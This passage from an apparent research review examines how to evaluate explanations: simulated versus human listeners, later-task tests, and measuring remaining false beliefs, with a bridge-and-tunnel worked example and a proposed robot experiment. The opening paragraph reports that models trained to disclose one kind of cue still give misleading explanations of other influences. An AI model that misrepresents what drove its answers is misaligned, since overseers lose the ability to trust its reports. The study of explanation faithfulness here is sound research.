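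The training did not carry over from one kind of change to the other. It also hardly helped with cues against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. The score for these rose from 53 to 57 percent, compared with 34 to 72 percent for cues in favour of an answer. A model can therefore be trained to disclose one kind of influence while its explanations of everything else stay about as misleading as before.

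### Can a language model stand in for a human listener?

Most of these results depend on language models, which are much cheaper than human participants. The models may be good enough for ranking explanations even if their scores differ from people's. Suppose people would score 60 percent with explanation A and 64 percent with explanation B. A model that scores 15 points higher than people with both explanations still ranks them correctly. But if it scores 15 points higher with A and only 10 points higher with B, its scores are 75 and 74, and it ranks the worse explanation first. The ranking reverses when the model's error favors the worse explanation by more than the real difference between the two.

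*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) checks such rankings against five studies with people, using 14 models that can process both images and text. Earlier work had compared models with people in psychology experiments, or in a single study of AI explanations. This is the right kind of check, but it requires human results, so it can't show in advance that a model will be a good substitute for people on a new task.

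Hong and Roth's results give reason for caution about simulated listeners. Explanations helped both the simulated listeners and people, but the simulated listeners' gains were about 7 to 15 times as large. Part of the difference may come from the models answering more often, since they also had to decide whether they could infer the new answer at all. On the questions that people had judged, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random yes-or-no guesses.

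The result also depends on the model used as the predictor. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, the predictor with the lowest initial accuracy gained 11.9 points from explanations, while the one with the highest gained 4.8. Hong and Roth saw a similar pattern, and in the August study the effect of trained explanations changed direction depending on the predictor. People gained only two points, although their initial accuracy of 61 percent left plenty of room for improvement, so they should not be treated as just another weak predictor. Mayne and colleagues found that their five predictors ranked the 18 models in much the same order, but this agreement among language models doesn't show that they agree with people.

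Corrections are also hard to test this way because the simulated listener has to start with the false belief being corrected. Researchers can instruct a model to respond as if the bridge were open, but it may accept the correction more readily than a driver who crossed the bridge yesterday, and it won't reproduce the driver's other mistakes unless researchers include them. Simulated listeners seem most useful for discarding bad explanations before a study with people.

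### Testing performance on a later task

Another approach is to test whether people do a task better after the explanation. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) reports a study in which 131 people used a planning tool with one of two explanation interfaces, one of which relied on a language model. They practised on a small problem for up to ten minutes, then worked on a harder one. They received a £4.20 fee and could earn up to £5 more depending on the quality of their best plan.

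The bonus gave people a reason to understand the explanations, not just approve of them. But the researchers kept only participants who had used the explanation interface at least once. As in the map studies, this leaves out people who never asked for an explanation, so the results may be better than a designer could expect from ordinary users.

Task performance is close to what users care about, but whether it reveals a false belief depends on the task. The listener who wrongly thinks that the Fetch robot could crouch instead of tucking its arm may still direct it perfectly for weeks by always having it tuck. A test can reveal an uncorrected belief only if it includes a decision that depends on that belief.

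### Testing for false beliefs that remain

One study has measured a false belief directly. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) describes three situations in which a driver had misunderstood what a car was doing. In an online version with 120 people, some saw an explanation produced from the car's own system and others saw a generic one. All then rated how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken view. Agreement averaged 3.37 with the specific explanation and 5.46 with the generic one, a large difference.

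Using a generic explanation for comparison was a good choice because it rules out the effect of merely receiving an answer. But the study's questions covered only the mistake the researchers already knew about, so they could not detect other false beliefs, including any the explanation had created.

A fuller test would have four steps:

1. Ask listeners how likely they think various statements are, including true ones and ones that the explanation won't mention.
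2. Give some of them the explanation, others a placebo of similar length, and others a full model patch.
3. Ask about the same statements again.
4. Give them decisions that depend on the statements the explanation left out.

Suppose the app tells the driver only that the bridge is closed. He assumes the app would have mentioned a closed tunnel, and he starts to worry that the river has flooded part of the ring road. In fact, the tunnel is closed and the ring road is clear. The table shows the squared error of each belief, which is zero if he is certain and right and one if he is certain and wrong.

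| Statement | Truth | His probability before | After | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is open | false | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| The tunnel is open | false | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| The ring road is clear | true | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Total | | | | 1.15 | 0.97 |

His total error has fallen, but two of his three beliefs are now less accurate, so reporting only the total would make the explanation look successful. Researchers should therefore report separately how many false beliefs the explanation corrected, how many it left or created, and how many true ones it weakened. Finally, they should give him another trip for which the tunnel would be the obvious route and see whether he chooses the tunnel.

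Asking about the tunnel beforehand could spoil the test by making him think about it, so some participants should skip the first questions. A fixed list of questions may also miss beliefs that the researchers didn't anticipate. *Human-Aware Belief Revision* (2024) asked people to describe how they would revise what they know, which can reveal unexpected changes. But it also told them that the explanation was trustworthy. A test of whether explanations correct beliefs should leave that out, because it partly measures whether people believe the explanation.

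A good first experiment would use the Fetch robot. One group would hear that moving requires a tucked hand and that tucking lowers the torso. The other would hear that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking lowers it. Formal checks can't distinguish these two explanations, and a question about the robot's plan shouldn't either. Each person would then direct the robot through the same job without help. People in the second group have no reason to prefer tucking to crouching, so about half of them might leave the arm out, while nobody in the first group should. About 20 people in each group would be enough to detect this difference. A second job, in which the robot starts with its arm tucked and its torso raised, should reverse the result.
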